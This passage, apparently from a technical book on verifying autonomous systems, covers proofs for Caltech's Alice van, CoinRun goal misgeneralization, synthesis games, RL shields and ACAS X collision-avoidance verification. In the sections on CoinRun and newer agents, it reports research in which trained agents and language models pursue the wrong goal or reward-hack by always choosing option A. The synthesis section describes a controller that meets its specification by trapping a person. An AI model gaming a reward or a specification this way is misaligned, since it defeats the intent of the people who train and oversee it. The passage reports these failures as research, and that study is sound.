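### The proof for Alice

The path is a series of straight segments between waypoints. Let d be the van's distance to one side of the current segment, and e its heading error, the angle between its heading and the segment. Then d changes at the rate v sin e, and the controller aims for the steering angle

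φ = −(k₁d + k₂e)

where k₁ and k₂ are positive constants. The further the van is from the path, or the more it points away from it, the harder it steers back.

A limit on d alone is not an inductive invariant, because a van at the limit that is pointing outward will cross it. The proof therefore uses sets that also restrict the heading and speed. There is a whole family of them, I₀, I₁, I₂ and so on, and the set Iₖ contains the states in which

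- |d| ≤ εₖ, so the van is close to the path
- |k₁d + k₂e| ≤ φₖ, so the controller never asks for a steering angle above φₖ
- v is between a minimum and a maximum, and the minimum is high enough for the van to steer at angle φₖ.

To illustrate the boundary check with made-up numbers, let k₁ = 0.02, k₂ = 0.5, εₖ = 5 metres and φₖ = 0.08 radians, with L and δ as before. The minimum speed is 0.08 / 0.1 = 0.8 metres per second.

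When the van is at the boundary d = 5, the second condition becomes |0.1 + 0.5e| ≤ 0.08, so e lies between −0.36 and −0.04 radians. The van must be pointing between 2 and 21 degrees back towards the path, so d is falling.

The other boundary to check is where the steering angle reaches its limit, for example where k₁d + k₂e = −0.08. For each metre the van drives, sideways drift lowers this sum by at most 0.02 × sin 0.36, or about 0.007, while turning raises it by 0.5 × tan 0.08 / 3.5, or about 0.011. The sum therefore rises, moving back inside its limit.

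The controller sets the steering once per control cycle and holds it until the next, whereas this calculation assumes that it responds instantly. The proof accounts for the delay in two cases. If the van was near the steering boundary at the last update, the steering angle was already large enough to make the motion there point inward. If it was further inside, the angle may have been too small, but the van will not reach the boundary before the next update as long as the cycle is short enough. The longest permitted cycle is the shortest distance to the boundary divided by the greatest speed at which the state can change. With a maximum speed of 5 metres per second, the proof's conservative formula gives about 0.035 seconds.

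The turns make the family of sets necessary. When the van switches to a new segment at a waypoint, its heading error jumps by the angle between the old segment and the new one. Along a long enough segment, the controller keeps reducing the deviation and heading error, so the van's state moves from I₀ into the smaller set I₁, then into I₂ and so on. By the end of the segment, the state is far enough inside I₀ to remain there after a jump.

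The proof also shows that the van reaches each waypoint, which is a liveness property. In I₀ the speed never falls below the minimum and the heading error stays under 90 degrees, so the distance to the next waypoint keeps shrinking.

### What the proof requires of the other components

The model leaves the path planner and the braking function unspecified, so a new path or a braking command can arrive at any time. The proof fails without restrictions on these inputs, and the steps where it fails show which restrictions are needed. Mitra and colleagues summarise them as three conditions: braking must not be too frequent, turns must not be too sharp for the length of the path's segments, and the control cycle must not be too slow for the van's maximum speed. They define each condition exactly in the full proof.

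- Braking may begin only above a certain speed, and must end before the van slows to that speed. The threshold is slightly above the minimum speed in the invariant, to allow for one control cycle of delay.
- A longer segment may end in a sharper turn. In the numerical example no turn at a single waypoint can exceed about 9 degrees, because k₂ times the angle has to fit within 0.08. When the planner issues a new path, the path must also start at the van's position and point roughly the way the van is heading.
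- The control cycle must be short enough for the van's maximum speed, as in the calculation above.

The first two conditions conflict. Sharper turns require a larger φₖ, which raises the minimum speed, so braking has to end sooner. In the example, doubling εₖ and doubling φₖ to 0.16 would permit turns of up to about 18 degrees but raise the minimum speed to 1.6 metres per second. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues explain that the team had never quantified this trade-off, and so had allowed both sharp turns and braking at low speed. In their simulations, the van completed a sharp left turn in 9.6 seconds when its path met the conditions, but stuttered as Alice had when the path violated them.

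They conclude that the design was "not inherently flawed" and that a poor choice of parameters caused the failure. This is a little generous, because although the proof shows that suitable parameters exist, nothing in the original design gave the path planner the steering limits at a given speed. Wongpiromsarn's own diagnosis is that the planner has to take the controller's constraints into account. A table of the tightest possible turn at each speed might have been enough to prevent the stutter, without a proof. But the team would first have had to notice that the planner needed that table, and writing down a model of each component's environment is a systematic way to identify such needs.

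### How far the guarantee reaches

The first report on the analysis, *Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems* (2008), appeared about a year after the failure, when the components to model were already known. The paper shows that a proof can explain such a fault and rule it out, but it is weaker evidence that the team would have found the fault in advance among all the possible interactions of dozens of programs.

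The guarantee also doesn't cover a van that is standing still or has only just pulled away, because the invariant requires a minimum speed, yet the merging test began with a full stop. The emergency brake isn't allowed to bring the van to a halt either, though an emergency sometimes requires that. The theorem is about staying near the path, so it rules out collisions only if the planner keeps every path far enough from obstacles. The model contains no other cars, and its controller always has the van's exact position.

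Finding the invariant took human insight. Checking a proposed set is fairly routine, but the first guess usually fails and needs extra conditions, such as the one on heading. Software can search for invariants of a given shape. For the small example with s, one tool found the interval from 0.8 to 1.2, which is valid but twice as wide as the one Wongpiromsarn and colleagues found by hand. They also proved Alice's invariants by hand.

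Mitra and colleagues also describe a way to use simulations to produce proofs. An ordinary simulation covers a single starting state. But if the equations guarantee that executions that start close together stay close for some time, one simulation can cover a tube of executions around it, and a finite number of tubes can cover every starting state. In 2013 this method worked only for a limited time span and for models without open choices, so it could not yet handle a model in which paths and braking commands can arrive at any moment.

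### Checking other connections between components

Wongpiromsarn used SPIN to check the finite-state logic in Alice's driving software that handled emergency stop commands from the organisers. The program read the latest command once per cycle. If "pause" arrived mid-cycle and "run" followed immediately, the program read only "run", and the van did not stop. Like the daemon in Remote Agent, it missed an event between two checks. The logic was correct only if the program ran at least once after every command, an assumption the team had not noticed until model checking exposed it. They changed the software to queue the commands and process them one by one.

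The controller orders gear changes but does not communicate directly with the gearbox, so its record of the current gear could be wrong. Wongpiromsarn also proved that either this record is right or the controller commands full braking. The proof derives this from rules for each component, for example that the controller sends no new gear command until it has received a response to the last one, and from the assumption that the network eventually delivers every message.

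Each proof covers only a few components, and Wongpiromsarn writes that verifying a whole vehicle like this is slow and requires experts. Partly for that reason, the same group turned to computing controllers directly from temporal logic specifications.

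## Learned game players on changed levels, and controllers computed from specifications

Programmers wrote the control programs of Remote Agent and Alice by hand. Engineers can also train a controller through trial and error or compute one from a specification. A trained agent can succeed in every training environment and then pursue the wrong goal in a new one, as happened in a well-known experiment with the video game CoinRun. A computed controller comes with a proof, but the proof depends on how the designers describe the environment.

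### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for some of the results, and gradually changes to collect more reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents this way to play CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and was the only source of reward. A neural network chose each move based on the screen image. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a few of them. In every level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

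For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that in new conditions an agent keeps its skills but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent no longer does anything sensible.

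In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 changed levels. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin was often in its way. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

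The agent might have learned either to move right or to reach the wall, since the two had always coincided. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to find out which, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. They also examined the agent's critic, a second component that estimates future reward and guides the training. Its estimates were highest at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The component that chooses actions had therefore learned to move right instead of seeking the coin, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall.

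In the original levels the coin is always at the end, so running right and fetching the coin are the same behaviour, and testing on those levels could not have revealed this. The reward was correct, but the training levels contained an unwritten assumption about where the coin would be.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. In another replication, described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere. A little variety is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region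 was quite large. The trainer also has to know which feature to vary.

Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom work for the company Aligned AI, tried to do without that knowledge. Their algorithm used data from changed levels, without any rewards, to produce two candidate goals. A person then chose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, so this result is hard for others to assess.

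### Training on the worst levels

A simple calculation shows why ordinary training can miss the problem. Suppose scores on each level range from 0 to 1, and training stops once an agent's average score is within 0.01 of the best possible. If the coin lies away from the end in at most one training level in a hundred, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 1 point on each such level, and so at most 0.01 on average, which means training may stop at this agent. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove the general version of this result, which shows that the failure is possible but not that it will happen.

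They also prove that a different training objective excludes it. An agent's regret on a level is the best achievable score minus the agent's own score. An adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is greatest, instead of levels being drawn from a fixed mixture, and the agent is trained to minimize that regret. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret on levels where the coin is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels until the agent changes. If an agent can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret everywhere, so an agent within 0.01 of the optimum for this objective is within 0.01 of the best possible score on any mixture of the levels available to the adversary.

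This theorem, too, depends on assumptions. The trainer must be able to produce the revealing levels, the reward must be correct on them, and the adversary must be perfect or fall short by a known amount. In experiments with small grid worlds, existing regret-based methods misgeneralised less than ordinary training but sometimes still did so.

### The same failure in newer agents

Language models can also learn the wrong behavior from a correct reward. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and rewarded language models for answering correctly. The correct answer was option A in all 1,266 training questions, so a model could earn the reward by solving the problem or by always choosing A.

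Mishra and colleagues then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82 to 31 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and the model chose A 94 per cent of the time. Some language models could still do the mathematics. When another language model judged Qwen2.5-3B's answers, it found that in about 66 per cent of cases the written reasoning supported the correct answer but the selected option was wrong. The figure was 19 per cent under a simpler check that compared only the numbers.

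The preference for A sometimes spread to other subjects. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 72 to 80 per cent of questions about topics such as biology and logic, compared with 24 to 32 per cent after training on shuffled answers. Larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy, although size alone did not explain which models were affected. Further training on shuffled questions corrected some affected models but left others with a preference for A.

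Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a more extreme case in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first taught a small language model to respond as one of two characters, each about half the time. One character answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and the other did the reverse. Rewarding correct answers to A-labelled questions then raised accuracy on them from 40 to 63 per cent, but accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40 per cent to zero. Training had only selected the character that refuses questions labelled B, and the model had lost no knowledge, since the questions were the same.

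These experiments use fairly small language models or deliberately build in the failure, so they do not show how often it occurs in leading systems. Other failures in new conditions have different causes. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* that agents trained to use software tools performed worse when the requests, the tools or the subject area changed, which is a loss of capability. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited Goal Drift* that language-model agents in a simulated stock-trading task often drifted from their goal after being given the transcript of a weaker agent that had drifted. The cause was the transcript rather than the agents' training.

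In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them to reach a second object. Afterwards, they offered each agent pairs of objects. By giving each object a single score, they could predict which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of new pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in their own maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Intuition is therefore a poor guide to which feature an agent will pick up, but Brown and Young built a simple mathematical model that predicts their agents' choices well from the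 training history.

### Synthesis as a game

Reactive synthesis computes a controller from a specification instead of learning one from examples. It treats control as a game in which the environment and the agent take turns without end. The environment chooses what the sensors report, the agent chooses an action, and the agent wins if the resulting sequence satisfies the specification. A strategy gives the agent's next action for every possible history, and a winning strategy satisfies the specification whatever the environment does. The synthesis program either computes a winning strategy, which then serves as the controller, or reports that none exists. *Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory* (Raju, Ehlers and Topcu, 2021) points out that this requires more than planning in a predictable world, where a single sequence of actions that works is enough.

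In 1989, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed that the worst-case time for synthesis from temporal logic grows doubly exponentially with the length n of the specification, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. This is about 4 billion for n = 5 and about 18 billion billion for n = 6. Zhu and De Giacomo (2022), in *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights*, give the same bound for tasks that end, so restricting the agent to such tasks does not improve the worst case.

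Many practical specifications fit a much easier pattern called GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1. Its core is an implication:

(□◇a₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇aₘ) → (□◇g₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇gₙ)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and □◇a, read "always eventually a", means that a happens again and again forever. The formula requires that if the environment does each of a₁ to aₘ again and again, the agent does each of g₁ to gₙ again and again. Designers add rules about how each side may start and move. Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar showed in 2006 that a computer can solve such games in time proportional to the cube of the number of states. As in model checking, the number of states can still be enormous.

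### A safety game worked by hand

Games with only a safety requirement are even easier. In a small example, a robot moves along a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 5, and a staircase begins after cell 5. The robot's speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step it may raise or lower its speed by one, or keep it, and it then moves forward at the new speed. The requirement is □ (position ≤ 5).

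There are 6 × 4 = 24 states. Let (4, 2) stand for cell 4 at speed 2. The calculation begins with all 24 states and removes those from which the robot cannot avoid the stairs.

1. Remove every state in which all choices take the robot past cell 5 immediately. At speed 3 the slowest choice is 2, so (4, 3) and (5, 3) go. At speed 2 the slowest choice is 1, so (5, 2) goes. At speed 0 or 1 the robot can stand still.
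2. Remove every state in which all choices lead past cell 5 or to a removed state. From (3, 3), braking to speed 2 leads to (5, 2), which is already gone, and keeping speed 3 leads past cell 5. So (3, 3) goes.
3. Look again. Every remaining state now has a choice that leads to another remaining state. For example, the robot can brake from (2, 3) to (4, 2), then to (5, 1), and then stop. Nothing changes, and the calculation ends.

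The 20 states that remain form the winning region. A controller is safe if it starts there and always chooses a move that stays there. Checking for danger only one step ahead is not enough. In state (3, 3), the robot is two cells from the edge and can brake without falling on this step, but it will fall on the next one.

### The icy floor

So far the environment has had no choices. Now suppose the floor may be icy, so that whenever the robot brakes, the environment chooses whether its speed falls or stays the same. If braking can fail every time, a moving robot is never guaranteed to stop. The calculation removes (5, 1) in round 1, (4, 1) in round 2 and eventually (0, 1) in round 6, leaving only the six states at speed 0. Fourteen states that were safe on the dry floor are no longer safe. One is (2, 3), from which the robot can slide to cell 5 on its first step and down the stairs on its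 second.

An intermediate assumption is that braking never fails on two attempts in a row. The table lists the safe cells under each assumption. The middle column covers the case where the robot's last attempt to brake did not fail.

| Speed | Braking always works | Braking never fails twice in a row | Braking may always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 |
| 1 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 4 | none |
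| 2 | 0 to 4 | 0 and 1 | none |
| 3 | 0 to 2 | none | none |
| Safe states | 20 | 13 | 6 |

The first assumption gives the robot the most freedom, but the controller's guarantee doesn't apply on an icy floor. The last assumption holds on any floor, but under it the robot is safe only if it never moves. If the specification also requires the robot to start from a standstill in cell 0 and eventually stop in cell 5, a controller exists only under the first assumption. Under the middle one, a robot that enters cell 5 at speed 1 might not brake in time and could fall. A controller can guarantee only that the robot stops in either cell 4 or cell 5, not which one.

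Designers face the same dilemma when the environment includes people. In an example by Raju and colleagues, a robot sharing a workspace with a person has to keep clear of the person and recharge, which means staying at one of three charging stations for two steps in a row. A synthesis program will report that no controller exists, because the person could always move into the robot's lane and force it to back away. Yet an engineer could easily write a controller that works if the person sometimes stays out of the way.

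### Assumptions that the agent can break

The obvious fix is to add an assumption about the person, but this can lead to a perverse solution. Suppose there is a single charging station, in an alcove with one exit. The designers assume that the person vacates it again and again:

□◇ (station free) → □◇ (robot charging)

While the person is in the alcove, the robot parks in the exit. The person can't leave, so the station is never free again. This makes the left-hand side of the implication false and the whole implication true. The robot has met its specification without ever charging, and it has not touched the person. A synthesis program looks for any strategy that makes the formula true, and trapping the person may be the simplest one.

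Zhu and De Giacomo avoid this by requiring the controller to succeed against every environment strategy that satisfies the assumption whatever the agent does. If the robot can trap a person, the designers cannot assume that the person will leave. They have to replace that assumption with one the person can always satisfy, such as leaving within ten steps whenever the exit is clear. The deadline is needed because Zhu and De Giacomo allow only safety properties as assumptions. Blocking the exit no longer makes the assumption false, so the robot still has to charge. To compute the controller, they first solve a safety game for the environment to find the moves that let it keep satisfying the assumption. They then solve the agent's game against only those moves.

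Rupak Majumdar, Piterman and Anne-Kathrin Schmuck proposed another remedy for GR(1) in 2019. Their controller must always leave the environment able to do what the designers assumed it would do, which directly rules out trapping the person.

Rational synthesis does not assume that the environment is hostile. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin (2024), in *As Soon as Possible but Rationally*, argue that it is often easier to say what people or robots are trying to achieve than to describe how they behave. The controller then has to work only when the others pursue their own goals sensibly, which in one version means that nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. This makes the mathematics harder. When the players want to reach their targets at the lowest cost and the environment contains at least two of them, it is not known whether any algorithm can always decide if a controller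 exists. The designers also need to know the others' goals.

Raju and colleagues suggest assuming instead that the other party has limited memory, and they model the person as a machine with a fixed number of internal states. A machine with three states can block at most two of the three charging stations, while one with four can block them all. Against the three-state machine, the robot can move about safely, observe which stations stay free, and then charge at one of them. Deciding whether an agent can safely learn about its environment in this way is still hard in the worst case, but it is easier than the problem without the memory limit. The assumption may still be false, since a real person can remember more than the model allows.

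### Shields

Many tasks involve good behaviour that nobody can fully specify, such as driving smoothly, but people can specify some things that must never happen. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) therefore let an agent learn good behaviour through reinforcement learning while a shield keeps it inside the winning region. They compute the shield in advance by solving a safety game. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe. On the dry floor, a shield would allow the robot at (2, 3) only to brake. At (4, 1), the robot could stop or keep its speed but not accelerate.

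The shield does not need a full description of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank that must neither run dry nor overflow. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. Each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. The shield can be built without knowing how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the agent has to learn. After the valve opens, the tank can gain up to 6 litres before the valve may close again, so the shield prevents the agent from opening it above 93 litres. After the valve closes, the tank can lose up to 3 litres before the valve may reopen, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres.

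In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. It moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees, which gives a turning radius of about 23 pixels. The shield's only input was which side of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away, a distance that leaves room to turn. Computing the shield took two seconds. The car with the shield never crashed and learned faster than the car without it, which was still crashing at the end of the experiment. In a submarine game, the shield made the agent surface before its oxygen ran out and left its overall performance unchanged.

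The results are encouraging, but the shields read the car's position and the submarine's oxygen level directly from the simulators. A real car's shield would rely on sensors, which can be wrong. The shield also usually has to stay in place after training, because an agent may keep making unsafe choices if the shield has always replaced them. Even punishing the agent for those choices during training does not guarantee that it will stop making them.

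A more serious limitation is that, in the game, Alshiekh and colleagues count every play in which the environment departs from its model as a win for the agent. This is reasonable for the proof, which requires the agent to succeed only in environments that match the model. But if the dry-floor robot slides on ice, its shield enters a state that counts as permanently won. Every action from there counts as safe, so a shield built exactly this way would stop blocking actions when the robot most needed it. An engineer would want the shield to raise an alarm or switch to an emergency routine instead.

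### Shields with an uncertain model

One response is to put probabilities into the model. Suppose braking fails one time in ten, independently of earlier attempts. At (5, 1) the robot has a 10 per cent chance of falling. At (4, 1) it falls only if two attempts in a row fail, so the chance is 1 per cent if it brakes. A shield with a risk limit of 5 per cent would let the robot enter (4, 1) but not (5, 1). The limit applies to each decision, so small risks can add up over a long run.

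*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that computes shields with such thresholds for small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to cross a slippery area without touching lava. In another, it has to avoid an opponent, and the shield allows for the opponent's worst possible behaviour. The tool can generate the mathematical model automatically because the world is a computer program whose rules it can read.

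For a real floor, someone has to estimate the probabilities, and errors can matter a great deal. If braking fails three times in ten instead of one in ten, the risk at (4, 1) rises from 1 to 9 per cent, well above the tolerance. A cautious designer who knows only that the rate lies between one and three in ten can compute the shield for the worst value, which will make it safer but also make it block more actions.

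In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond Static Environments*, Delgrange (2026) argues that current methods for combining learning with verification either need an accurate model of the dangers, require knowledge of the full dynamics, or do not scale to large environments. Delgrange proposes that agents learn a model that a verifier can analyse, and a measure of how far to trust each part. For example, a warehouse robot might discover a shortcut that its model predicts to be safe only because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark this route as uncertified until the robot has gathered more data. For unfamiliar surroundings, a language model could write a candidate model as a program, and a model checker would test it and return any inconsistencies for correction. This is a research agenda rather than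 a working system. It also leaves a difficulty that CoinRun illustrates, because data from levels with the coin at the end give no indication that it could be elsewhere.

### Why a shield would not have fetched the coin

A shield against enemies and obstacles would not have fixed the CoinRun agent's behavior, because the agent could already avoid them and running past a coin breaks no such rule. The missing requirement was that the agent eventually take the coin, written ◇ (coin taken), which is a liveness property. As long as the agent can still turn back, no single step to the right violates this property, so the shield has no action to block.

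A time limit gets around this. In the version that Armstrong and colleagues used, each level ended after 1,000 steps, and "The agent takes the coin within 1,000 steps" is a safety property, for the reason Lamport gave about deadlines. A shield for it would let the agent run to the right until the last moment when it could still reach the coin, then force it back. But the shield would need an accurate model of the level, including the enemies, and would have to be able to collect the coin by itself, so the learned agent would contribute little. Anyone who thought to write this requirement would also have realised that the coin might lie elsewhere, and could have moved it in 2 per cent of the training levels.

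Synthesis could have produced the same failure. If the requirement is ◇ (coin taken) and the coin is always at the end of the level in the model, a synthesis program may well return a controller that runs to the right without checking where the coin is. That controller would be correct by construction, but it would run past a coin in the middle of the level. However, the designers would have had to write the coin's position into the model, where a colleague could question it. For the trained agent, the assumption existed only as a regularity across 100,000 levels.

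## Aircraft collision avoidance from TCAS to ACAS X

Large airliners carry an agent that monitors the surrounding traffic and advises the pilot to climb or descend when there is a risk of collision. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so pilots are part of the agent's environment. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing one such agent, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), in the 1970s after a series of mid-air collisions. Its intended successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a very large table computed in advance.

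### The collision over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter collided at nearly 35,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigators, records 71 deaths, which was everyone on board. The aviation journalist Learmount gives the sequence of events from the flight recorders and the air traffic control tapes:

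1. An air traffic controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly, and they start to do so within seven seconds.
2. While they are descending, TCAS advises them to climb. The 757's crew receive the opposite advice, to descend, and follow it immediately.
3. One of the Tupolev's pilots points out that the system says "climb". Another answers that the controller is guiding them down. The controller then repeats the instruction to descend.
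4. TCAS advises the Tupolev's crew to increase their climb. They continue to descend.

The two advisories were compatible and would have separated the aircraft if both crews had obeyed. TCAS depends on pilots following its advice, but a human controller was telling the Tupolev's crew to do the opposite. The crew had no clear rule for this conflict. Aviation Safety Network's summary of the investigation describes the regulations and procedures for such systems as "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* adds that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted the ambiguous international rules in different ways.

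According to *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), Lygeros and Lynch had already proved by hand in 1997 that two aircraft using TCAS would pass with at least a certain vertical distance between them. They assumed that one aircraft receives an advisory to climb and the other an advisory to descend. That assumption held at Überlingen, but no such minimum distance can be guaranteed when a pilot does the opposite of the advisory.

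### How ACAS X chooses its advice

The designers of ACAS X start from a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state of an encounter and every advisory. They set a large penalty for a near-collision and a small one for each advisory, because pilots will not accept a system that keeps interrupting them. If the penalties were 1,000 and 10, for example, an advisory would be worth issuing only if it cut the chance of a near-collision by more than one percentage point.

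Dynamic programming finds the best advisory by working backwards. One second before the aircraft pass each other, the expected penalty of each advisory can be calculated directly from the probabilities. Those penalties are then used to calculate the ones for two seconds before, and so on back to the start of the encounter. The computer stores a score for every advisory in every state. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the stored scores about once a second and issues the best of 16 advisories, or none.

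The synthesis methods in the previous section search for a controller that succeeds whatever the environment does. ACAS X's table only minimises the average penalty, so it may allow a small risk of collision to avoid many alarms. The average is also only as accurate as the probabilities in the model.

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, put the table at 29,212,664 interpolation regions, which give rise to at least half a trillion cases. The exact number of grid points comes from multiplying the number of values for each quantity:

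- 45 relative altitudes
- 25 vertical speeds for each of the two aircraft
- 33 combinations of the previous advisory and the pilot's response to it
- 101 horizontal distances
- 187 relative horizontal speeds and 37 directions.

The product is 648,591,384,375 points. From each one, the pilot can follow the advice in infinitely many ways, and the advice may change every second. Neighbouring entries in the table can also differ arbitrarily, so checking one entry gives no assurance about the next. Even a perfect table could not prevent every collision, because two aircraft may already be too close to avoid each other.

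### A safe region for a climb advisory

Jeannin and colleagues, working with the ACAS X developers, first worked out a safe region for each advisory without using the table. A safe region is a set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory always prevents a near-collision. They could then check whether the table gives each advisory only inside its safe region.

A near-collision means that the other aircraft, called the intruder, comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the aircraft receiving the advice. The exclusion zone around that aircraft is therefore shaped like a hockey puck, 1,000 feet across and 200 feet high.

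As a simplified example, suppose two aircraft are flying level and head-on, closing at 800 feet per second. ACAS X advises one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more. The pilot immediately accelerates upward at no less than a quarter of gravity (about 8 feet per second squared).

1. The aircraft gains at least 4t² feet in the first t seconds. After about 3.1 seconds it has gained 39 feet and is climbing at 25 feet per second. From then on, it has gained at least 25t − 39 feet.
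2. An intruder that starts at a distance of r feet comes within 500 feet horizontally after (r − 500)/800 seconds.
3. By then, the bottom of the exclusion zone must be above the intruder. The bottom is 100 feet below the aircraft, so its height is at least 25t − 139.

Let h be the intruder's height above the aircraft's starting altitude. Putting the time from step 2 into step 3 gives the condition for safety:

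h < (r − 500)/32 − 139

This formula applies when r is more than 3,000 feet, which gives the aircraft time to reach its full climbing speed. For an intruder at the same altitude, h is zero and the advisory is safe if r is more than about 4,950 feet. A pilot who climbs faster than the advisory requires only increases the gap. But the advisory sets no upper limit on the climb, so the pilot could climb into an intruder above the climbing aircraft's path. The safe region therefore excludes all positions above that path.

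The full model allows for a delay before the pilot responds, typically five seconds. In the worst case, the pilot accelerates downwards at 0.5 g during that time. The aircraft drops 200 feet during the delay and another 400 feet before it starts to climb, so it takes about 45 seconds to get 100 feet above its starting altitude. This increases the safe distance in the example from 4,950 to about 36,000 feet. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that such a manoeuvre may be unrealistic.

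They modeled the encounter as a hybrid system and found an invariant for it, as in the proof for Caltech's van. They then used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for such systems, to show that no near-collision happens if every advisory meets its safe-region condition. Their formulas use symbols where the example has numbers, so the formulas also apply to later versions of the table.

When the aircraft are not approaching head-on, the proof uses the intruder's path relative to the other aircraft. If this path passes 300 feet to one side of the centre of the exclusion zone, it crosses a strip of the zone that extends 400 feet either side of its midpoint instead of 500, and the rest of the argument is the same.

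The safety condition must hold at every moment of the encounter, and stating it that way is convenient for a proof. But checking billions of table entries requires a formula without time in it, like the one above, and deriving these formulas by hand took considerable effort. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin, 2022) automated this step, using the fact that either a corner of the moving shape or, where the path turns, one of the shape's sides traces the boundary of the region.

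### Fifteen billion counterexamples

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues compared the safe regions with the table of version 13 in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). They counted a grid point as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the safety condition there and another advisory would have met it. Assuming that pilots take three seconds to respond, they found 15,160,434,734 counterexamples, or 2.3 per cent of all grid points. Assuming an immediate response, they found 15,639,730,729, or 2.4 per cent.

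The remaining 97.7 per cent included points at which no advisory met the condition, so not all of them were safe. The 2016 study ran for about eight days on a cluster of ten computers and again found about 15 billion counterexamples. This was a higher proportion, about 8 per cent, because the study covered only the roughly 196 billion states with no previous advisory. In another 10 to 13 billion states, no available advisory met the condition.

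In one counterexample, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing head-on at 200 feet per second, so they will pass in 20 seconds. The intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet per second, while the other aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second. If neither pilot does anything, the intruder passes about 560 feet below the other aircraft. ACAS X advises the climbing pilot not to climb. The pilot levels off after gaining another 68 feet, and the intruder passes only about 32 feet above the aircraft.

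Jeannin and colleagues traced a similar case mainly to the table's inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would pass, and the developers began improving those estimates. The developers had independently found the behaviour in the 4,000-foot example by simulation, so a proof was not the only way to find it.

The developers regarded many other counterexamples as false alarms. ACAS X often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if necessary. The first safe regions, however, required every advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined an advisory as "safeable" if it is safe or if a later advisory can still make it safe. This reduced the number of counterexamples to between 31.6 million and 898.7 million, depending on how quickly and how hard the pilot reacts.

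One of the remaining cases is a real trap. An intruder is 300 feet above and 1,500 feet away, descending at 3,000 feet per minute. The aircraft below is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and ACAS X advises its pilot to maintain the descent. ACAS X can later advise a descent of at most 2,500 feet per minute, so the intruder keeps catching up from above. A climb would have avoided the near-collision.

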